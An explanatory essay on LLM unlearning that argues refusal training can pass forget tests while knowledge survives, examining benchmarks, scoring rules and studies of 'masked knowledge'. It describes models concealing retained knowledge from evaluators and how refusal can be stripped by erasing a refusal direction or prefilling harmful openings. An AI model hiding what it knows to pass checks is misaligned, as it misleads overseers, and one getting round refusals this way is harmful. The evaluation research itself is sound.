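# Why a model trained to refuse can pass an unlearning test and keep the knowledge

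## Unlearning, forget sets and refusal training

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The idea began in privacy research, mostly on image models, and has since spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. What these models learn is spread over billions of numerical weights, with no entry that an engineer could look up and delete, so an unlearning method changes the weights. Researchers usually test the result by asking the model questions about the chosen knowledge and counting the correct answers. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" also gives no correct answers, even if its weights still hold the knowledge, so a good score can mislead.

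The oldest reason for wanting a model to forget is privacy. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consider how this might apply to a private individual who appears in one Wikipedia article in a model's training data. Another reason is copyright, over which newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). A newer reason is safety, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want developers to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks from a model before offering it to the public. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can get around refusals with specially crafted prompts, known as jailbreaks. Unlearning for safety was therefore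 meant from the start to do more than refusal training, by removing the knowledge so that a jailbreak cannot extract it.

The cleanest way to honour a deletion request is to throw out the data and train the model again from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make this the definition of unlearning. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget and $R = D \setminus F$ what remains. Training involves chance, so training on $R$ gives a distribution over possible models $\Theta_R$. If $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, approximate unlearning requires

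$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution, Dist is some chosen measure of distance and $\tau$ is a tolerance. Exact unlearning demands that the two distributions be identical. Hardly anyone can afford to check this for a large model. Retraining costs too much, and the developer may no longer have the full training pipeline or know which documents taught the model a given fact.

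The *forget set* contains the questions or texts whose knowledge the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains those on which it should perform as before. *Forget accuracy* is the share of forget-set questions the model answers correctly, and researchers interpret a lower figure as better forgetting. The *retrained reference* is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, used as the standard for how a model behaves when it lacks the knowledge.

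### Layers, activations, logits and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector on its own. Many researchers think that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge. The intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay fixed until somebody trains the model further. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A *circuit* is the small set of components and connections that causally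 produce a given answer. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) works with a circuit of ten MLPs for one model's answers to biology questions.

### WMDP, TOFU and MUSE

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions to cover material close to hazardous knowledge without revealing its most sensitive parts. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release. The scoring program takes the option with the highest logit among A, B, C and D as the model's answer, so a model without the relevant knowledge scores about 25%.

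TOFU, a Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 200 authors invented by the model GPT-4, with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 (that is, they train an existing model further on this material) and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the facts are new to the model, a retrained reference costs only another round of fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues score the answers by their word overlap with the true answer (a measure called ROUGE), by the probability the model gives to the true answer, and by a *truth ratio*:

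$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of five wrong answers in the same style. The exponents correct for length. A low ratio means that the model still favours the right answer. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retrained reference. The resulting p-value is the benchmark's "forget quality", and a high value means that the test detects no significant difference between the two models.

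*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests the unlearning of memorised text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It uses ROUGE to measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original and how well the model answers questions about the content. For a third score, it runs an attack that tries to tell forget-set texts from texts the model never saw, and compares the attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on a retrained one. Three further criteria, which concern the deployer, are whether the model stays useful, whether the method can handle large unlearning requests, and whether it can handle repeated ones.

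Of the forgetting measures in these benchmarks, only TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's privacy score use a retrained model as a reference. WMDP accuracy and the ROUGE scores measure only whether the model fails to produce the right answer. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later studies kept TOFU's questions but dropped its retrained reference, and judged forgetting by whether the model failed to reproduce the answer.

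### What the methods change

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big],$$

with $\theta$ for the weights, $\mathcal{D}_f$ and $\mathcal{D}_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ for the importance of keeping everything else intact. The methods differ mainly in the forget term $\ell_f$.

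*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the true answer to a forget-set question less likely. It has no built-in stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent used alone soon ruins the model, which then writes gibberish.

Their own method, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), applies the same downward push but multiplies it by a weight,

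$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^\beta},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model and $\beta$ a constant. The weight starts at 1 and fades towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

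*Representation misdirection* (RMU) trains the model so that hazardous text shifts the activations at a chosen layer away from their usual values, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. Li and colleagues call the method CUT and take the direction of the shift from the difference between a prompt that calls the model a novice and one that calls it an expert. Xu and colleagues describe RMU as steering towards a fixed random vector. CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

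*Activation redirection*, or *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), also moves activations, but toward those of prompts the model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries. The method computes the difference between the average activation on these prompts and the average on the forget set. The basic version then trains one weight matrix in one MLP until forget-set questions produce activations shifted by that difference. As a result, the model responds to those questions as it does to the prompts it already declined, by saying that it cannot answer.

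### Training on "I don't know"

The most direct way to get a refusal is to train on refusals. Maini and colleagues take every question in the forget set, replace its answer with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants, and fine-tune the model on the result together with the retain set. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, the loss under weights $w$ is the usual one for language models,

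$$\ell(x, w) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} -\log P_w\big(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}\big),$$

which is small when the model finds each token of the answer likely, given the question and the tokens before it. Write $L(S, w)$ for the average of this loss over a set $S$, $S_R$ for the retain set and $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ for the forget questions with their new answers. Refusal fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(S_R, w) + L\big(S_F^{\text{idk}}, w\big).$$

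The true answers to the forget questions appear nowhere in this loss. Training pushes the model to respond to those questions with a refusal, and whatever happens to the stored facts happens as a side effect. (The paper calls this method "Preference Optimization", a confusing label for what is ordinary fine-tuning.)

There is also a version that really does use preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the version for unlearning, in which a refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$ is the preferred reply and the forget-set answer $y_f$ the rejected one. With these put into the DPO loss as Zhang and colleagues write it, the quantity to minimise is

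$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}}|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f|x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely than it was in the original model, and also when the true answer becomes less likely. Unlike $L_{\text{idk}}$, then, it does act on the true answer, though only on the probability of writing it in reply to that prompt. NPO is what remains of this formula, up to a constant factor, after one deletes the refusal term. Maini and colleagues tried DPO as well and found it unstable, which is why they settled on the simpler loss.

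### Suppression, removal and three tests

*Behavioural suppression* stops a model from giving an answer but leaves the knowledge in its weights, while *removal* eliminates the knowledge. Xu and colleagues state that refusal alone does not establish removal, and Yoon and colleagues class both "I don't know" training and LUNAR as ways of setting a policy for what the model will answer. Li and colleagues raised this concern when the benchmarks were introduced, noting that an unlearned model might keep hazardous knowledge and merely refuse to answer.

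Whether the retained knowledge matters depends on the purpose of unlearning. If the aim is only to keep chatbot users from seeing a certain text, reliably withholding it may be enough, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. It is not enough if an attacker can jailbreak or fine-tune the model, which is the threat that motivates the work on hazardous knowledge.

Researchers who claim removal support it with different tests. One test is whether the model resembles the retrained reference, and a refusing model can differ from that reference simply because it refuses. Shen and colleagues asked several versions of a model for the date of a contract between two invented companies. The true date was 06-02-1998. The retrained model, which had never seen the contract, made up another date, 05-09-2002, while the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date. The paper counts LUNAR's reply as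 the better one, and for a user it probably is. But the paper also presents LUNAR as imitating a retrained model that admits its ignorance, and in this example the retrained model did not admit ignorance. The test is also hard to apply to WMDP, which does not correspond to any well-defined part of a model's training data, so there is no obvious reference to retrain.

In another test, called a *relearning test*, researchers briefly train the unlearned model further and measure how quickly the lost answers return. Any model can learn facts it is trained on, so researchers need to compare the unlearned model with one that lacks the knowledge. If the unlearned model learns the answers faster, it probably still had the knowledge.

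Sadhu and colleagues look for the mechanism that produces the answers. They imagine two unlearned models with the same accuracy on the forget set. In one, training has dismantled the circuit that produced the answers, while in the other the circuit is intact and a later layer turns its output into a refusal. On their account, only the first counts as removal, and telling the two apart requires measuring the circuit again after unlearning.

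The three tests can give different results. A model that gradient ascent has reduced to writing gibberish might pass the second and third, but it fails the first because a retrained model still writes normal sentences.

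## How a refusal turns into a low forget score

Suppose a forget set contains 100 questions with four options each, and the original model gets 76 of them right. Refusal fine-tuning then teaches it to answer all 100 with "I don't know" and changes nothing else. The model's new forget accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Under *generation scoring*, researchers let the model write a reply and grade it. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the model scores 0. Under *forced-choice scoring*, they take the option the model considers most probable as its answer. The model cannot refuse, and it still scores 76. A model that never learned the material can only guess, so it scores about 25 under either rule.

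The table adds an ignorant model that declines to answer and a model that has learned to avoid the right option.

| Model | Generation scoring | Forced-choice scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 76 |
| Has the knowledge, refuses these questions | 0 | 76 |
| Ignorant, guesses | about 25 | about 25 |
| Ignorant, declines to answer | 0 | about 25 |
| Has learned to avoid the right option | 0 | 0 |

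Three of these models score 0 under generation scoring, and only one of the three is ignorant.

A model that guesses on all 100 four-option questions will score about 25, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 4.3$, so it will rarely score below 12. Its chance of scoring 0 is $0.75^{100}$, about 3 in 10 trillion. Refusal is the obvious explanation for a 0 under generation scoring, but it is impossible under forced-choice scoring. There, a 0 means that training has taught the model to rank the right option below the others, which it can do reliably only if it still carries information about which option is right. If the right option always ranked last, anyone who noticed could get a perfect score by picking the last-ranked option.

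Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this "anti-knowledge" in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, which studies models that take both images and text. They require that, after unlearning, a model's ranking of the options give no usable hint toward or away from the correct answer. Yet they treat lower multiple-choice accuracy as better, and their method brings one model down to 1.67% on the forget set. Random guessing would average a score that low only if each question had about sixty options. By their own criterion, this looks more like avoiding the correct answer than not knowing it, unless the scoring counted some refusals as wrong answers.

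Methods that never train on refusals can also produce avoidance. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied several unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to facts about celebrities. They report stopping training once forget accuracy fell to 0.33, the level of guessing on that dataset, but list a forget score of 0 for every method. They also estimated how much each neuron (here, a single number within an activation vector) pushed the model towards or away from the right answer. In most of the unlearned models, the push away grew more than the push towards shrank.

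### The same example in logits

A single question shows why the two rules disagree. Let the options A to D have logits 3, 1, 0 and 0, where A is correct, and let the first token of a refusal have logit −5. Leave out the rest of the vocabulary. The softmax function gives

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}+e^{0}+e^{0}+e^{-5}} \approx \frac{20.09}{24.81} \approx 0.81.$$

Now let fine-tuning raise the refusal logit from −5 to 8 and leave the other four alone:

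$$P(A) = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}+e^{0}+e^{0}+e^{8}} \approx \frac{20.09}{3005.8} \approx 0.007.$$

The refusal token now has a probability of about 0.99, so the model will almost certainly refuse if it is free to write. Forced-choice scoring considers only the four options:

$$P(A \mid \text{A, B, C or D}) = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}+e^{0}+e^{0}} \approx 0.81.$$

The refusal logit does not appear in this last fraction, so raising it cannot change the result. All four options are now about 121 times less probable, but their order and proportions have not changed.

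Studies that report "multiple-choice accuracy" may use different scoring rules. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) gave models WMDP questions with the options listed, but took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary as the reply and counted anything other than a letter from A to D as a refusal. Under that rule the example above is a refusal, although the question is multiple-choice. An instruction to reply with a single letter also suppresses much of the refusal before any scoring rule is applied. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it lowered the probability of the refusal token from about 0.5 to about 0.05 on questions that the model mostly refuses when it has to answer in its own words.

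The example is simplified in a way that favours the knowledge surviving. Training that raises the refusal token also pushes down every other token in proportion to its current probability, so if the training prompts listed the options, A would be pushed down the most at first. This effect weakens as the refusal becomes more likely. If the training questions are open-ended, as in TOFU, the option letters have little probability to begin with, so training barely pushes them down. Only measuring a real model can show how much of the original ordering remains.

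### Refusing everything and refusing selectively

A retain set makes it easy to detect a model that refuses every question. If the retain set has 100 questions and the original model also gets 76 of them right, a model that refuses everything scores 0 on the forget set, but its retain score falls from 76 to 0 as well. A *selective* refuser declines only the forget-set questions, so it scores 0 on the forget set and 76 on the retain set, which is the best possible result on these two measures.

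Refusal fine-tuning aims for selective refusal, because its loss includes the retain set with the original answers. Chen and colleagues also want the share of questions on which the model abstains to approach 1 on the forget set and 0 on the retain set. They consider this good behaviour in a model that has also lost the knowledge. Neither condition tests for that loss, so a model that merely hides the answer can meet both.

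*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". The trained model then answered 400 retain-set questions on closely related topics, each in its original wording and in nine paraphrases. Refusal-style replies, including a few that only repeated refusal words, made up 4.2% of the 4,000 responses. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions on topics close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Changing the target answer to "Don't know that" gave the same forget score of 0%. These figures show that a model can learn to confine a refusal quite tightly to one subject, but they cannot settle whether the method produces lasting forgetting, as the paper claims.

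Training can also extend the refusal to rewordings of a question. *RULE* (2025) first trains the model to refuse forget-set questions and fill-in-the-blank versions of them, then uses reinforcement learning to extend the refusal to paraphrases and indirect references. If that works, rewording the question will no longer reveal that the model is only refusing.

### Word overlap and answer probability

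Many benchmarks compare the model's text with a reference answer instead of offering options to choose from. ROUGE-L recall finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts and divides its length by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Her father was a baker", the refusal "I do not know the answer" shares no word with it and scores 0. A model that has never seen the fact might guess "Her father was a teacher", which shares four of the five words and scores 0.8. The refusal therefore looks like much better forgetting than real ignorance does. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) illustrates the same flaw with TOFU answers that are factually wrong but score highly because they copy the reference's phrasing.

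Using a dataset of invented contracts, Shen and colleagues retrained three models without the forget set, and the models' answers still had ROUGE-1 scores (overlap in single words) between 0.26 and 0.34. Yoon and colleagues conclude more generally that a lower score is not always better, since a blanket refusal can push the score towards zero and away from the retrained reference.

*GONE* (2026) still defines unlearning efficacy as 1 minus ROUGE-L recall, so a plain refusal scores close to the maximum. The paper mentions the danger of "surface-level refusal" and adds a second score based on questions about neighbouring facts. But that score is also an average of ROUGE-L recall, so it falls too if the model also refuses the neighbouring questions.

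A refusal's wording can also lower its score. R-TOFU, a version of TOFU for models that write out their reasoning before answering, combines ROUGE-L with two measures of similarity in meaning. According to *REDaCT* (2026), a refusal that repeats the person's name and the question's topic gets a ROUGE-L of 0.20 to 0.40 and a mediocre combined score, although it discloses nothing. About 1% of the reference answers in one forget set are statements that no information is available, so a correct refusal to those questions is scored as if the model had recited the secret. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared several styles of "I don't know" training on its smallest forget set. Training the model to reason its way to uncertainty gave an average score of 0.60, against 0.48 for a flat refusal in the reasoning. *R-TOFU* attributes the difference to blocking reasoning steps that could rebuild the answer, but some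 of it might come from the form of the reply, because the metrics are so sensitive to phrasing.

Answer probability works differently, because the researcher supplies the true answer and asks how probable the model finds it. TOFU uses $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the true tokens before it. Consider a ten-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9, and suppose refusal training lowers only the first of these, to 0.007. The measure falls from 0.90 to

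$$(0.007 \times 0.9^{9})^{1/10} \approx 0.55,$$

and for a twenty-token answer it would fall only to 0.71. So this measure can leave a visible trace of the knowledge where ROUGE-L shows none, provided that the training has changed little beyond the first token.

TOFU's truth ratio works even better in this case. If the right and wrong answers in the ratio begin with the same words and have the same length, a refusal lowers the probability of each by the same factor, which cancels out, just as the refusal logit did in the four-option comparison. A model that refuses but keeps the knowledge should therefore fail TOFU's comparison with the retrained reference, even though its ROUGE-L is perfect. Maini and colleagues had asked, in general terms, how anyone could know whether a model that always abstains still holds the information. But the truth ratio helps only if researchers use it to measure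 forgetting. In its TOFU tests, *EvoMU* (2026) counts lower answer probability and lower ROUGE-L as effective unlearning, and lists the truth ratio only among the measures of what the model should keep.

### Why fine-tuning arrives at a refusal

A safety-trained chat model can already refuse, so refusal fine-tuning only has to make the forget-set questions trigger a refusal. This probably takes a smaller change to the model than removing facts spread over many layers.

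Research from 2024 suggested how small the change might be. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They repeated this at different layers and token positions and kept the difference vector $\mathbf{r}$ that worked best on a separate set of prompts. To test it, they erased that direction from every activation $\mathbf{x}$ in the model,

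$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now complied with many of them. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ at a single layer had the opposite effect on harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

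More importantly for unlearning, scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed after the team built the erasure permanently into the weights. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, against 79.9 before, and 90.8 on the mathematics test GSM8K, against 91.2. The largest model of each family did lose between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. In these models, researchers could switch refusal off without much effect on knowledge. Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof and admit that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

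Later work still finds that a single direction can control refusal, but it finds more than one such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), and some were close to 0. Adding any of the directions raised refusals in much the same way, but removing them had less uniform effects. After the team removed the direction for unsafe requests, models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two other findings that qualify the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of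 directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a model's representation of harm from its representation of refusal.

These findings matter for a model trained to say "I don't know", because that reply is more like a statement of missing information than a safety refusal. Erasing the safety direction might not remove the reply, and an examiner could then mistake the surviving refusal for missing knowledge. Ordinary safety refusals do seem to be separate from knowledge. When Epifantsev and colleagues erased the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, the model became less likely to start a refusal on open-ended WMDP questions, but its choice among the lettered options hardly changed.

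*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examined where in a reply safety training takes effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could therefore already continue a refusal, but lacked the tendency to start one.

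To test whether safety training had used this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to the trained model and the base model and compared their predictions for each next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Consistent with this, when they wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer for the trained model, it continued with harmful text more than half the time once the opening was long enough. They attribute this to the training data, since people rarely write examples in which an answer starts to comply and then refuses.

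Another reason is that the loss pushes hardest on the start of the refusal. For a target token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to that token's logit has size $1-p$. In the four-option example, the refusal token starts with a probability of about 0.0003, so the gradient's size is almost 1. Once the reply has begun "I do not know the", a competent model may give "answer" a probability of 0.99, which reduces the size to 0.01. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for this effect. If the base model gives every token after some position a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then at the start of training the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights. Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely.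 In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening words but levelled off at around 0.5. The paper presents this as support for a weaker version of the claim.

Refusal fine-tuning for unlearning uses the same kind of loss as safety training, on short, formulaic replies, so its effect is probably also concentrated on the opening tokens. Qi, Lyu and their colleagues tested safety training, however, not unlearned models. In later work by other researchers, *A2D* (2025) reports the same pattern in diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as normal in current models.

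Safety training does not have to act mainly on the first few tokens of a response, however. ShallowDefend trains a model to assess the conversation before it replies, and most of the change falls around that assessment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which also trains safety through reasoning, reports a difference from the base model that persists through the whole response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 when the training examples followed a staged order. Unlearning methods could use similar designs, which would make a supplied opening less likely to draw out the answer. But suppressing an answer at every position only lowers the answer's probability, and the facts could remain in the weights.

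## Experiments that ask the same question in another format

If refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins, a question format that doesn't allow a refusal should elicit the answer. Epifantsev and colleagues tested this on two ordinary safety-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using the WMDP questions. They first removed the four options, reworded the questions that no longer made sense without them, and had Llama answer each question ten times and Qwen eight times. Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. They then asked the same questions with the options restored and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

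Refusals almost disappeared, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten attempts. Llama also got those questions right about as often as the ones it had never refused, and in some subjects more often. So for these two models, a refusal is not evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. But neither model had undergone unlearning, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a model still knows afterward.

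The lettered format removes the option of refusing, and in Llama, though not in Qwen, choosing a letter also seems to compete with refusing. The team switched off ten of the attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to Llama's answer letters. On questions Llama usually refused, the probability of the correct letter then fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

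### Two controls with unchanged weights

Chen and colleagues include two comparison models that certainly still have the knowledge, because nobody altered their weights. The benchmark consists of questions about invented people, each with a portrait and a short biography. The researchers first taught these facts to Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text. It then correctly answered 61.67% of 120 multiple-choice questions about the people it was later supposed to forget.

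For the first control, the team added an instruction to each question telling the model to reply with exactly "I don't know". The second control used a *steering vector*, a fixed vector added to a model's activations while it runs, in this case at the last layer. To compute it, they asked the model 32 questions twice, once with an instruction to answer and once with an instruction to say "I don't know", then averaged the differences between the activations and scaled the result.

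Both controls score 0% when the model writes its own reply. The first refuses every question, and the second refuses 92.5%. For the forced-choice score, the team also told the model to output one letter. The table gives both scores for the controls and for several versions of FASD, the team's unlearning method.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Weights changed by unlearning? | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Forced-choice accuracy (%) |
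|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 61.67 | 64.17 |
| Told to say "I don't know" | no | 0.00 | 43.33 |
| Steered towards refusal | no | 0.00 | 45.83 |
| FASD | yes | 5.00 | 15.83 |
| FASD without its knowledge channel | yes | 42.50 | 50.00 |
| FASD without its behaviour channel | yes | 53.33 | 58.33 |

The controls' forced-choice scores are far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the zeros under ordinary scoring reflect suppression. But the forced-choice scores are about 20 points below the original model's. In the earlier logit example, where only the refusal token moved, forced-choice accuracy would not have changed. Real interventions evidently change the options' logits too. The steering vector is the same for every question, so it may favour certain letters whatever they stand for. The first control probably scores lower because the model has to follow two contradictory instructions.

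A common way to correct for guessing makes the size of the problem clear. Suppose a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Solving for $k$ gives 0.52 for the original model, 0.24 for the model told to say "I don't know" and 0.28 for the steered one. The correction therefore misses about half the knowledge in the last two models, whose weights are unchanged. A 20-point fall in forced-choice accuracy is not, on its own, evidence that an unlearning method has removed any knowledge.

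### Training forgetting and refusal separately

Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD) trains forgetting and refusal through separate losses, called "channels." Distillation means training one model to match another's output probabilities, and here the other model is a frozen copy of the original.

The *knowledge channel* acts only on the words that contain the secret. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", these are the two words of the name. Let $S$ be the positions of their tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $c_t$ everything before it, including the image and the question. The channel compares the model in training with the frozen copy through

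$$\rho_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|c_t)}$$

and minimises

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\in S}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho_t)\Big].$$

This is essentially the NPO loss, applied to the name alone.

The *behaviour channel* trains the model to refuse. The model writes eight replies to a forget-set question. The frozen copy, prompted to act as if it had no information about the person, then gives probabilities for each next token, and the model learns to match them. Once a reply contains "Jasper", the frozen copy tends to continue with "Norwood" despite its prompt, so the team sets the probability of such tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Another channel uses the frozen copy, now given the right answers, to preserve the model's replies about everyone else.

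The full method scores 5.00% under ordinary scoring, far below chance, and 15.83% under forced choice. Refusals account for most of the ordinary score's shortfall, since 70% of the replies were exactly "I don't know". Refusals may also explain why a smaller model scored 1.67% with this method.

The forced-choice score is 19 correct answers out of 120, while guessing would give about 30, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The low score may reflect some avoidance of the right option, but this would hardly help an attacker. Always picking the option the model ranks last would be right 24.17% of the time, and guessing among the three options other than its first choice would be right about 28% of the time. Chen and colleagues also rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter. Average accuracy was 27.71%, compared with 56.04% for the original model. By this test, FASD leaves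 almost no usable preference for the right answer. Neither control comes close to this result under forced choice.

The team then retrained the model with parts of the method missing. Without the knowledge channel, it still refused well. GPT-4o-mini rated its refusals 4.10 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for the full method. Yet forget accuracy was 42.50%, and forced-choice accuracy was 50.00%, higher than in either control. The result supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that abstention can conceal knowledge. Part of the fall from the original 64.17% may be general damage, because accuracy on the people the model was supposed to remember also dropped, from 59.79% to 49.18%.

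The opposite ablation fits their account less well. With the behaviour channel removed and the knowledge channel still active, forced-choice accuracy is 58.33%, only about six points below the original. On its own, the channel meant to remove the knowledge lowers this score less than the channel meant to teach refusal. Only the two channels together bring it below chance, and the reason is not clear from the ablation. The channels' names therefore reflect what their designers intended more than what each channel does.

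The variant without the behaviour channel also shows that a model can hide knowledge without refusing. The judge gave it 4.88 out of 5 for not revealing the secret in open replies, but only 1.09 for appropriate refusal, a score that the marking scheme reserves for unsupported guesses. The model mostly made up wrong answers to open questions, but picked the right answer more than half the time when given a list.

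### Text models trained to refuse

The clearest case for text models comes from *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine unlearning methods, including a form of refusal fine-tuning called IDK+AP, on WMDP's biology questions. The refusal-trained model declined many of the questions when they were open-ended but kept a high accuracy when it had to choose among the options. Gu and colleagues call this "masked knowledge".

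In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned another model, Zephyr-7B, to refuse questions drawn from hazardous material, then tested it on 500 questions from each of two WMDP subjects. Its accuracy went from 63.70% before training to 64.81% after in biology, and from 43.68% to 40.92% in cybersecurity. With 500 questions, chance can move a score by about two points, so neither change is good evidence that the training affected accuracy.

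These numbers would be good evidence of hidden knowledge if the model refused the same questions when asked openly, but there is reason to doubt that it did. When the team applied the same kind of training to a smaller Llama model, using questions about the Harry Potter books, its ROUGE-L score fell only from 32.13 to 31.02. The original model scored 2.18 when a prompt told it to act as if it had never heard of the books. If the refusal training had worked, the score should have fallen much further. If it also failed on WMDP, the 64.81% comes from a model that hardly changed.

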